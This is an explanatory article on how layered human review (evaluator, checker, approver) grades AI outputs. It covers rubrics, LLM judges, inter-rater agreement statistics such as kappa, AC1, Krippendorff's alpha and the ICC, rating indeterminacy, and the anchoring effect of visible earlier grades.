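# Multi-stage human review of grades given to AI outputs: anchoring, rubber-stamping and shared error

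## How evaluators, checkers and approvers produce a grade

In multi-stage human review, several people in turn handle each grade given to an AI system's output. An evaluator reads the output, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question, and gives it a grade, which may be a score like 4 out of 5 or a label like "pass". A checker reviews that grade, and an approver signs it off. "Grader" means anyone who grades, at any stage. Companies and research groups use the grades to compare models, to judge whether a system is ready for release and to test automatic graders. Every stage takes expert time, and organizations usually accept this because they believe a grade handled by three people is more accurate than one person's. Whether the later stages improve accuracy depends mostly on what the checker and approver can see and how much of the work they redo.

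### Why some outputs need human grades

A computer can grade some outputs alone, for example by running generated code against tests or comparing a date extracted from a contract with the date on file. It does much worse with a summary of a legal dispute or advice to a worried parent, where many answers are acceptable and a fluent one may be dangerous. Older automatic metrics measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer in wording or meaning. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, points out that overlap is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct or well reasoned.

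An LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems, is a cheaper alternative to a human grader. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared such judges with physicians on five medical tasks. Three commercial models graded the same responses against the same rubric and disagreed with the physicians and with one another. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5 gave an average of 59%, 15 points below the physicians, while Gemini matched the physicians' average. On another set, Gemini graded lower than the physicians. No base model reached the physicians' own level of agreement on all five tasks, and because the gap changed from task to task, no fixed correction would make a judge's grades match the physicians'. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, so the exact gaps may be out of date. Measuring them still requires a set of human grades,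 and Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found that this use of human grades is growing.

Human graders usually work from a rubric, a written statement of what to look for and what earns each grade. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points on the list. Suppose a list has three criteria: +5 for telling the user to call an ambulance, +3 for asking about current medication and −4 for giving a wrong dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about medication and gives a wrong dose scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

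Other rubrics apply the same scales to every output. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had experts grade AI-written consulting reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including data integrity and analytical rigour. For data integrity, 0 means fabricated data and 3 means that the grader could verify every fact. Under their acceptance rule, a single 0 rejects the report, so one mistaken grade can decide the outcome. Rubrics tend to make graders more consistent because they replace a general impression with narrower questions, but they still require judgement, and two consultants can disagree about whether the same report's errors are "minor".

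### What passes from one person to the next

In the same project, three AI research agents each answered 70 consulting tasks, producing 210 reports. One former consultant graded each report on the five criteria and on about 15 pass-or-fail checks specific to the task, and wrote a justification for each score. The checker, a second expert from a separate pool, then received the task, the worked solution, the report with its files, and the first expert's grades and justifications.

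The checker had three options. "Confirm" left the grade unchanged. "Edit" overwrote it with a new grade, accompanied by a new justification and a one-line reason. "Reject/Return" sent back the whole set of grades for a report, for instance when the pass-or-fail checks needed more than three corrections or the report contained a fabricated citation. Asthana and colleagues told checkers to ask whether the first grade was defensible, not whether they would have given the same one. Two thoughtful experts may differ by a point on a four-point scale, and checkers were to leave such differences alone.

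That chain ends with the checker. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks for AI agents, used a chain that also had an approver. Another task writer reviewed each task for accuracy and realism, a lead reviewer compared it with the project's standards, and a third expert approved it as ready. These people were reviewing test tasks, not grades of AI outputs, but grading teams borrow the same division of labour. Under this arrangement, an approver may read the output afresh, or may see little more than a grade and a note that two colleagues are content with it.

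### Three arrangements

In sighted review, each person can see the earlier grade while working. The consulting project uses sighted review in sequence, with a second expert checking the first expert's work. This saves effort because the checker can go straight to the doubtful places, and it lets the checker examine the first expert's reasoning as well as the grade. The drawback, which Asthana and colleagues acknowledge, is that the project can't measure how far two experts would have agreed, because the second expert never graded the reports from scratch.

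Blind review means grading without seeing any earlier grade or comment on the same output. When two or more people do this side by side, it is called blind grading in parallel. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used this method while adapting HealthBench to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently judged whether an AI answer met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements. Two people who guess will also agree fairly often, so researchers prefer agreement coefficients that allow for chance. The physicians disagreed on about 220 judgements. A checker who could see the first grade and was told to accept any defensible one might have confirmed many of these, which would have hidden how hard the criterion was to apply.

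The same physicians also reviewed the wording of the criteria. This review was only partially blinded, because they saw the text but were not told whether it came from a translation, a model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. Hisada and colleagues cite anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by what is already written, as one reason for bringing in people who had not worked on the case.

Reviewing only disagreements saves even more labour. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), a small study with five tasks, a clinician and three language models each marked every criterion as met or not met. When at least two models disagreed with the clinician, the clinician reviewed the criterion again and made the final decision. This directs the expert's time to the grades most likely to be wrong, but if the clinician and the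 models make the same mistake, the criterion isn't reviewed and the wrong grade stands. The clinician is also reviewing their own grade, and may simply repeat it.

Some projects combine these arrangements. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians graded blind and in parallel, then a group centred on physician co-authors settled their disagreements. The group did not revisit judgements on which both physicians had agreed.

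### One pipeline step by step

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-BENCH*, describe a three-person procedure in unusual detail. EHR-Bench is a Chinese benchmark of 8,336 items for AI in recruitment, with tasks such as deciding whether a résumé fits a job. Its reviewers check the benchmark's reference labels (in effect, the answer key) rather than grades of AI outputs, but the same mechanics apply to checking grades.

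Software first looks for missing fields, impossible values, duplicates and fields that contradict each other. Qwen-plus, a language model, then flags labels that look wrong in meaning. Three recruitment experts do the rest of the review, after agreeing on the scope of each task and working through borderline examples together. The first reviewer examines every item, and those with unclear origins, missing evidence or a difficult judgement go to the second. The third, the adjudicator, settles disagreements by checking the original sources and the task's criteria. Each item ends as "pass", "revise", "pending" or "invalid", and an item that nobody can resolve stays pending. The experts also distinguish between a résumé that shows the candidate lacks a skill and one that doesn't mention it. An unmentioned skill goes to further review and does not automatically count as a "no".

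The experts saw a model's suggestions for part of this work. Besides the flags from Qwen-plus, an in-house model gave an initial judgement on 486 newly added résumé-job pairs before the experts decided. The experts had the final say, as Yang and colleagues stress, but we cannot tell from this what they would have decided without the suggestions.

Yang and colleagues state that the three experts' roles form an escalation process, so an item that looked easy to the first reviewer may have been read by only one person. To measure consistency, they ran a separate exercise in which two people labelled 760 items independently, and for the résumé-and-job pairs neither could see the source label. Agreement was high. On the 474 items with discrete labels, the chance-corrected coefficient averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. An audit of a further sample found 395 of 400 labels correct. If that rate held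 throughout, roughly 100 labels in the benchmark would be wrong.

Those figures are good, but they describe the finished labels and the experts' consistency when working from scratch, and they reveal little about the review chain. Judging what the second reviewer and the adjudicator contributed would require knowing how many labels they changed and how many of those changes were right. Outsiders cannot work this out because the public release leaves out the item-by-item review records.

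### What it means for a grade to be right

Suppose a very large number of independent graders use the same rubric to grade one chatbot answer from 1 to 5, and their grades average 4.0. That average is the answer's true score. Ana grades the answer on four separate days, each time with no memory of the last, and gives it 3, 5, 4 and 4. Her errors of −1, +1, 0 and 0 are random, meaning they have no consistent direction, and here they average to zero. Ben gives the answer 3 on all four days. His error is systematic because it is −1 every time, so his average stays at 3 however often he grades the answer.

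Reliability is how far repeated grading gives the same result, and Ben is more reliable than Ana. Averaging the grades of several people reduces random error like Ana's. Her grades have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the random error in an average of *n* independent graders is divided by the square root of *n*, so the average of four graders like her would typically be within about 0.35 of the true score. The average of ten graders like Ben would still be a full point too low.

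Now suppose that the answer cites a study that does not exist, and that graders using this rubric don't look up citations. A grader who did would give the answer a 2. The true score is still 4.0 by definition, though the name is misleading here. Validity is how far a result measures the quality it is meant to measure, and the 4.0 is a poor measure of factual accuracy. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives a common example: graders may consistently prefer longer answers when length has nothing to do with correctness, which would make their grades reliable but invalid.

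### When an added stage helps

A second reading by almost any competent person will reduce random error, provided they read the output afresh. Only a checker who does not share Ben's severity can correct for it, and someone has to search for the invented study to find that it does not exist. An added stage helps only if it brings information that the earlier stages lacked and the person at that stage acts on it.

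The consulting project used checks both with and without new information. Its checkers recalculated the final answer of each task and opened the sources behind any grade that depended on a citation, which could reveal things the first expert had missed. They also compared each score with its written justification. This comparison catches slips, such as a 0 beside a comment that describes a 1, but it would miss a confident misreading with a matching justification because it uses only what the first expert wrote. Checkers confirmed a grade by leaving a cell empty, so a confirmation doesn't show whether the checker worked through the evidence or skipped the line, although the checkers also gave each report overall star ratings.

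Few experiments have compared the grades that a full chain of evaluator, checker and approver gives AI outputs with the grades one person gives. Many papers don't even describe their quality checks. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the grades, a category that includes training and pilot studies as well as multi-stage checks, and about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. An earlier survey of papers that introduced text datasets, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), found a validation step in 41% of those that used human annotators. Papers that report a step don't necessarily test whether it worked. Much of the evidence on layered review therefore comes from exam marking and other fields where one professional checks another,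 and it may not fully apply to AI outputs.

In a simple example, an evaluator grades 1,000 chatbot answers pass or fail and gets 100 of them wrong. "Wrong" means that a full investigation, with every claim looked up, would give the opposite grade, so a grade can be wrong even if most graders would have given it. All 1,000 graded answers go to a checker and then to an approver, and none of the three people knows which grades are wrong.

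Either of them may overturn a grade, that is, change it, rightly or wrongly. With only two possible grades, overturning a wrong one always corrects it and overturning a right one always spoils it. If the checker overturns a share *c* of the wrong grades and a share *s* of the right ones, the number of wrong grades that reach the approver is

100 × (1 − *c*) + 900 × *s*.

A checker who changes nothing passes on all 100. A checker who makes changes reduces the number of wrong grades only if *s* is less than a ninth of *c*, because there are nine right grades that could be spoiled for every wrong one that could be corrected.

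## Statistics for consistency between graders

Calculating *c* and *s* requires knowing which grades are wrong, and few teams know that. It is much easier to have two people grade the same answers and see how often their grades match. Statisticians have proposed dozens of coefficients to summarize the result. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone. Papers on AI outputs mostly use a handful of them, but even these can give very different values for the same grades.

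### Percent agreement

The simplest statistic is the share of answers to which two graders gave the same grade. It is easy to understand, but careless graders can do well on it. Suppose two people each pass 80% of answers at random, without reading them. They will both pass 64% of the answers and both fail 4%, agreeing on 68%. The statistics teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects and chance accounts for all of that agreement.

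Percent agreement is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The two JHealthBench-L physicians agreed 75.6% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50% agreement if each had marked half of the criteria as met, but 74.5% if each had marked 85% as met. Percentages from different scales aren't comparable either, because two people match by chance less often on a ten-point scale than on pass or fail.

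### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to remove the agreement that chance would produce. If *A* is the observed proportion of agreement and *E* the proportion expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Chance here means that each grader keeps their own pass rate but assigns passes without regard to the answers. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

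Suppose two graders mark 100 chatbot answers pass or fail. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on 10, five in each direction. Each grader passes 90 answers, so *E* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, which is 0.44. On another 100 answers they both pass 45, both fail 45, and again disagree on five in each direction. They still agree on 90%, but now *E* is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

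Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out why this happens. Take two graders who are each right with probability *a*, on good and bad answers alike, and whose mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)², whatever share *P* of the answers deserves to pass. Kappa does depend on that share:

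κ = (2*a* − 1)² *P*(1 − *P*) / [(2*a* − 1)² *P*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *A*)/2].

If two graders are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of answers, whatever share of the answers deserves to pass. Their kappa, however, is 0.81 when half the answers deserve to pass, 0.61 when 90% do, and 0.25 when 98% do. A team that grades a good chatbot will therefore tend to have a lower kappa than an equally careful team that grades a mediocre one.

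Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different *E*. In Gwet's model, agreement by chance happens only when at least one grader is guessing, and a guess is a coin toss that matches the other grade half the time. How often graders guess is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the grades are spread. If *p* is the average of the two pass rates, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when half the grades are passes and close to 0 when nearly all are. Half of that gives

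*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

For the graders who both passed 85 answers, *E* falls to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. For the balanced set, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

Xie (2013) compared kappa and AC1 on yes-or-no data from two raters and argued that AC1 is the better choice. Vach and Gerke (2023) later reviewed whether AC1 can replace kappa. One reason for doubt is that AC1 can be high even when graders don't read the answers. Two people who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82%, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 assumes that graders who guess do so by coin toss, so a high pass rate counts as evidence that they were sure of their grades. But a bored grader probably just passes the answer instead of tossing a coin.

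| Results from two graders | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 both pass, 5 both fail, 5 disagreements each way | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 both pass, 45 both fail, 5 disagreements each way | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 81 both pass, 1 both fail, 9 disagreements each way (random grading) | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 118 both positive, 0 both negative, 5 and 2 disagreements (Gwet's example) | 94% | −0.02 | 0.94 |

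Gwet uses the data in the last row, in which two raters classified 125 people, to show how badly the older coefficients behave. A near-zero value looks absurd when the raters agreed on 94% of the people, but they gave seven negative classifications between them and never gave one to the same person. If the purpose of grading is to find the few dangerous answers, a result like this is no evidence that the graders can find them, and kappa is less misleading than AC1. AC1 makes more sense when passes and fails matter equally and there is good reason to think that the graders read everything. In either case, reporting the four counts takes only one line and lets readers see that the graders in the first row agreed on only half of the answers that each of them failed.

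Another fault of kappa, which Hayes and Krippendorff stress, is that it can rise when one grader is consistently harsher than the other, a difference that a team would want to find and correct. Suppose two graders both pass 40 answers, both fail 20 and disagree on 40. If the disagreements go 20 each way, kappa is 0.17. If the same grader is harsher in all 40 cases, kappa is 0.29. Their pass rates are then 80% and 40%, so less agreement is expected by chance, and the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa.

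### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

On a scale with several points, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for disagreements of different sizes. The analyst gives each pair of grades a penalty, adds up the penalties that the graders incurred, and divides by the total that chance would produce:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / expected penalty).

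Weighted kappa often weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the grades, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Suppose two graders score 100 answers from 1 to 3, each giving 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes, and they match on 60. Ordinary kappa is 0.39 however far apart they are on the other 40. If all 40 are one point apart, weighted kappa is 0.67. If all 40 are two points apart, it is −0.33.

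The analyst chooses the penalties by judgement. Using the plain difference between grades instead of its square lowers the weighted kappa from 0.67 to 0.52 with the same grades. A paper that reports a weighted kappa without its weights therefore leaves out part of the result. Equal steps in grade may also need unequal penalties. On the consulting reports, where a single 0 meant rejection, the step from 0 to 1 mattered far more than the step from 2 to 3.

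Kappa and weighted kappa in their original forms handle two graders who both grade everything. Grading teams are rarely so tidy, and a typical answer might go to any two or three of twenty people. Krippendorff's alpha was designed for this. It is

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e,

where *D*o is the average disagreement between grades given to the same answer, and *D*e is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from the pool of everything that everyone gave. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, illustrates the simplest case with two observers, Meg and Owen, who give ten items a 0 or a 1. They agree on six. Their 20 values comprise 14 zeros and 6 ones, and with two observers and two categories the formula reduces to

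α = 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095,

where the 4 is the number of items on which they disagreed. Agreement of 60% is barely better than chance here.

For grades on a scale, calculating alpha also requires a measure of how far apart two grades are. If the grades are treated as unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. For interval data, where each step on the scale is the same size, the measure is the squared difference. For ordinal data, where only the order of the grades is meaningful, the measure depends on how many of the grades given lie between the two. On one small dataset with four observers, Krippendorff obtains an alpha of 0.743 when treating the data as unordered categories, 0.849 as interval data and 0.815 as ordinal data.

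In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on how strong a political challenger appeared, from sure loser to likely winner. The observers gave 159 of a possible 200 ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff calculated an alpha of 0.76 when they treated the scale as ordered and 0.48 when they treated it as four unrelated categories. The ordered figure is higher because most disagreements were only one step apart.

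Alpha pools all the graders' grades, so unlike kappa, it isn't higher when one grader is consistently harsher. It is 0.17 for both versions of the 40 disagreements. Pooling doesn't correct for the mix of answers, however, and on the first set of 100 chatbot answers alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Some specialists in exam marking reject this approach. Tom Bramley, in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007), objects that an exam board wants to know how far its markers fall short of perfection, not whether they beat chance. He doubts that any single coefficient can do what Krippendorff hopes alpha will do, and prefers to report the share of exact matches and the distribution of the differences. This is good advice for a team that monitors its own graders on a fixed scale, but it helps less when comparing studies with different scales or pass rates. Also, a grader who passes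 everything will still match a lenient standard most of the time.

### Correlation and the harsh grader

Two graders can put answers in exactly the same order and disagree about every grade. Suppose one gives five answers 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a colleague who is always one point harsher gives them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The Pearson correlation between their grades *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) / √[Σ(*x* − mean *x*)² × Σ(*y* − mean *y*)²].

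The formula for *r* uses only the distance of each grade from that grader's own average. Since *y* is always *x* − 1, the average of *y* is also one lower, so the distances are identical and *r* is exactly 1. Yet the two graders never gave the same grade to the same answer, and if the pass mark is 4, one passes three answers and the other passes one.

A high correlation between two graders can hide differences in their marks. Bramley plots invented marks for a 20-mark essay in which the correlation between a marker and the principal examiner is 0.90, but several of their marks differ by three or more. The mean and standard deviation of the differences are more informative. In another of Bramley's examples, on a 15-mark question, the marker averages 0.8 below the examiner, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.39. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of the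 marker's marks lie between 6 below the examiner's and 4 above.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, deals with severity explicitly. It splits the variance in a set of grades into a part due to real differences between answers (*V*a), a part due to some graders being harsher than others (*V*g), and a remainder (*V*r) that covers random error and a grader's quirks about particular answers. For a single grader, the two main forms are roughly

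consistency = *V*a / (*V*a + *V*r)

agreement = *V*a / (*V*a + *V*g + *V*r).

For the harsh colleague and the five answers, consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.72.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms and showed how much depends on the choice. In their example, four judges rate six targets. The calculation uses mean squares, which are measures of variation from a standard analysis of variance: 11.24 between targets, 32.49 between judges and 1.02 for the remainder. For *k* judges and *n* targets, absolute agreement for one judge is

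(*MS*targets − *MS*rest) / [*MS*targets + (*k* − 1)*MS*rest + *k*(*MS*judges − *MS*rest)/*n*].

That gives 10.22 / (11.24 + 3.06 + 20.98), or 0.29. Consistency leaves out the 20.98, which comes from differences in severity, and the result is 0.71.

| What the coefficient covers | One judge | Mean of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Different judges for each target | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Same judges throughout, absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
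| Same judges throughout, consistency only | 0.71 | 0.91 |

All six values come from the same 24 ratings, so "an ICC of 0.91" and "an ICC of 0.17" could describe the same judges.

The right form depends on how the grades are used. If different people grade different answers and each grade is compared with a fixed threshold, whether an answer passes depends partly on who grades it, so absolute agreement is the right form. If every grader grades outputs from two chatbots and the analyst compares the chatbots separately within each grader's results, severity cancels out and consistency is enough. The statistician John Bartko held that consistency is never a proper measure for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, and their position is more convincing because a grader who is equally harsh on both chatbots doesn't distort the comparison. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha,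 measures the consistency of an average and also ignores differences in severity, so a high value doesn't show that graders agree.

Every form of the ICC also depends on how varied the answers are. If the error variance is 0.5 and the answers' true scores have a variance of 2, reliability is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. If the same graders score a set of answers that are all fairly good, with a true-score variance of 0.5, reliability drops to 0.50, even though they grade just as carefully.

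In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models (most now well behind the best) scored 150 items from six benchmarks, which ranged from sentence similarity to open-ended chatbot answers. With all the items pooled, the students' average scores were highly reliable on every scale, and so were the models'. But agreement among the models dropped sharply when the benchmarks of open-ended quality were analysed separately. This is probably partly because items from very different tasks tend to have very different scores, and that spread alone raises a pooled intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Li and colleagues recommend calculating the ICC for each task, which seems right for any mixed set of outputs.

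### How much another grader adds

The last column of the table above is higher than the middle one because averaging cancels random error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the mean of *k* graders is

*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

If *r* is 0.5, the average of three graders has a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A reliability of 0.5 means that true scores and errors have equal variance, say 1 each. Averaging three graders leaves the true variance at 1 and cuts the error variance to a third, so the reliability becomes 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The formula also reproduces the increase in each row of Shrout and Fleiss's table, for example from 0.29 to 0.62.

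The returns diminish quickly. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)],

so getting from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine graders. Shrout and Fleiss advise settling the number from a pilot study before the main grading begins.

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. An error they all share, such as never looking up citations, stays in the average and also makes them agree more often, which raises the *r* that goes into the formula. If the variance is 1 for the quality they are meant to grade, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.5 for each grader's individual error, two graders will correlate at 0.75. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.90 for three graders, but only 60% of the variance in their average reflects the quality they are meant to grade. The effective number of graders, meaning how many independent graders would provide the same information, can be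 much smaller than the actual number.

The formula also may not apply to layered review because it describes the reliability of an average, and layered review doesn't average grades. The final grade is either the evaluator's original grade or the checker's replacement. A team therefore can't claim the reliability of three graders just because three people were involved in the grade.

### Verbal labels

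Many papers describe kappa values in words. The best-known scheme, from 1977, labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect", though the statisticians who proposed it called its divisions arbitrary. Another scheme uses "good" and "very good" for the top two bands. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents competing sets of labels and treats them as only a guide.

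The labels are unreliable even as a guide. Two graders who are each right 95% of the time would have "almost perfect", "substantial" or "fair" (0.21 to 0.40) agreement, depending on whether 50%, 90% or 98% of the answers deserved to pass. Small samples also make the label uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for the 100 answers with a kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75, which covers everything from "slight" to "substantial".

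Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's rule that an alpha of at least 0.800 is customarily required, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions too, but Hayes and Krippendorff use such thresholds more carefully than most authors use labels. They estimated that if observers rated all the newspaper articles of interest, alpha would have about a 95% chance of falling below 0.80 and about a 1% chance of falling below 0.70. Whether 0.70 is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong grade, which no general scale of adjectives can reflect.

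### When more than one grade is reasonable

This section has so far treated every disagreement between graders as a failure. Hayes and Krippendorff share this view. They argue that data are worth analysing if they reflect properties on which other observers could agree, and that disagreement suggests personal idiosyncrasy or unclear instructions. Many language researchers now reject this view for subjective qualities such as helpfulness or offensiveness. They think some disagreement is information about the answer that a study should preserve.

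Two graders may disagree, but a single grader may also think that more than one grade is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, a chatbot's joke could be offensive under one reading of the rubric and harmless under another, and the rubric may not settle which reading applies. Most grading forms allow only one grade, so a grader who would accept either has to pick one, and the form doesn't record that the other was acceptable.

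Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke is offensive, and 65 choose "yes" and 35 "no". Perhaps 65 were sure it was offensive and 35 were sure it wasn't. The same counts would result if 50 were sure it was, 20 were sure it wasn't, and 30 would have accepted either answer and split evenly. In that second case, 80 people would accept "yes" and 50 would accept "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, researchers can infer what graders consider acceptable from forced choices only if the instructions specify how to resolve such cases, for instance with a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, researchers have to ask graders for every grade they consider acceptable (a "response set").

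The same ambiguity affects the first example in this section. The ten disagreements out of 100 might be ten mistakes, or they might come from 20 answers for which both graders found either grade acceptable and picked one at random, so that they differed on about half. Kappa is 0.44 in both cases. Retraining the graders would help with mistakes, but to prevent disagreements on answers where either grade seems acceptable, the rubric has to specify which grade to give.

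Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing the best LLM judge from eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice grades performed as much as 30% worse than those chosen using response sets, in which people give every grade they consider reasonable. On a task about toxic online comments, the model that ranked seventh of eight under forced choice was the best one under response sets. Newer models have since replaced these eight, but the ranking problem comes from how people recorded their grades, so it would affect the newer models too.

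Low agreement can still be a sign of error. A grader who accepts a fabricated citation, for example, has made a mistake. Response sets also postpone a decision that somebody must eventually make, and Guerdan and colleagues would leave it to whoever uses the grades. A content moderator, for example, may choose to remove anything that is toxic under any reasonable reading. Checkers in the consulting project were told to leave any defensible grade alone, which was an informal version of using response sets, except that nobody recorded which other grades would have been defensible. It would make sense for a rubric to permit one answer on matters of fact and a response set on matters of tone, and to calculate agreement separately for each.

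### Independent grades, and agreement on a wrong one

All of these coefficients require graders to work independently. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff says that graders must not discuss the task with one another and must work only from identical written instructions. Agreement will be deceptively high if the graders know each other well, receive thorough but undocumented training, discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. In each case they share something that isn't in the rubric, so another team with the same rubric wouldn't get the same grades.

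A confirmation rate from sighted review doesn't measure agreement, because the visible grade can pull the checker towards it. If a checker confirms 95 of 100 grades, a kappa calculated from that 0.95 has no useful meaning. A team that wants a coefficient has to set aside a random sample of outputs and have people grade them blind, as Yang and colleagues did for EHR-Bench. The graders should do this before any discussion, since two physicians who have just reconciled their grades will agree perfectly.

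Even then, the coefficient measures only whether other graders would give the same grades. Two graders who both give 4 out of 5 to the answer with the invented study agree perfectly, even if 4 is the wrong grade. Krippendorff ranks this kind of agreement as weaker evidence than accuracy, meaning a match with a trusted standard, but notes that such standards rarely exist. Bramley uses the word "accuracy" only when the correct mark is known.

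When each answer has only one correct pass-or-fail grade, one of the two graders is wrong whenever they disagree. The ten disagreements in the first example therefore mean that at least ten of the 200 grades are wrong. The graders agreed on the other 90 answers, and percent agreement, kappa and AC1 would be the same whether those 180 grades were all right or all wrong.

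## Anchoring: how a visible grade pulls the next one

A checker who sees that the evaluator gave an answer 4 out of 5 will often give a grade closer to 4 than they would have alone. This is called anchoring. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1974 that people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number usually adjust too little, even if that number has nothing to do with the question.

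In layered review, the starting number is a colleague's grade, which is evidence about the answer, so a checker may reasonably give it some weight. Anchoring differs from deference, in which a checker knowingly follows a grade they disagree with, because an anchored checker thinks the grade they give is their own opinion.

### Why a number has this effect

In the standard experiment, people first say whether the average annual temperature in New York City is higher or lower than 102 °F, and then estimate it. They give higher estimates than people who first considered a lower number. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Variations on anchoring* and note that after more than 40 years researchers still disagree about what causes the effect.

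Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment. People move away from the starting number in the right direction but stop too soon, perhaps to save effort. For example, a checker who would have given an answer a 2 sees an earlier grade of 4, works downwards, and stops at 3 because it already seems defensible.

In another explanation, the selective accessibility model, people who see 102 °F test whether it could be the right answer and recall facts that fit, such as hot summers. Those facts are still fresh when they make their estimate. Similarly, a checker who sees a 4 may look for whatever could have earned it. An evaluator's comments can also direct the checker's attention, since the checker will probably reread a passage that the evaluator underlined and may skim past an unmarked error.

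According to the scale distortion theory, the number changes people's sense of the scale. Next to 102, a temperature of 60 seems low, so someone who thinks of New York as mild picks a higher figure to express "mild". Similarly, a checker who has just seen a 9 out of 10 might give a fairly good answer a 7 instead of a 6, even though their opinion of the answer is the same.

Bahník and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 388 people in Prague. Participants estimated, for example, the weight of a donkey, sometimes after estimating the weight of an elephant or a fox. Estimating the elephant first raised estimates of the donkey's weight by 0.15 of a standard deviation, while estimating the fox first lowered them by 0.10, though the latter result could be due to chance. Merely asking whether an elephant weighs more than a donkey, without giving a number, had no detectable effect. This fits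 poorly with the selective accessibility model, under which the comparison should have brought to mind ways in which a donkey resembles an elephant. In another condition, participants first estimated the weights of both the fox and the elephant and pictured the two values on a scale, and the anchoring effect disappeared.

These results fit the scale distortion theory best, although Bahník and colleagues accept that the other theories could explain them with some additions. The results suggest that a visible grade would influence a checker less if the checker had clear examples of what a 2 and a 4 look like. But the effects were small, and the task was very different from grading. Participants were recalling general knowledge, and the first number was about a different animal and came without reasons. A checker has the answer, its grade and often a written justification, so all three mechanisms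 could operate at once, along with ordinary persuasion.

### A simple model of the pull

The size of the pull matters more to a grading team than its cause. A simple way to describe it is to treat the checker's grade as a blend:

sighted grade = *w* × earlier grade + (1 − *w*) × own blind grade.

The weight *w* is 0 if the checker ignores the earlier grade and 1 if they copy it. If *w* is 0.5 and a checker who would have given a 2 sees a 4, they give a 3.

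To see how this affects agreement, take the earlier case of a grader with a reliability of 0.5, where true scores and errors each have a variance of 1. If two such graders work blind and make unrelated errors, their grades share only the true scores, so the covariance is 1. Each set of grades has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 0.50.

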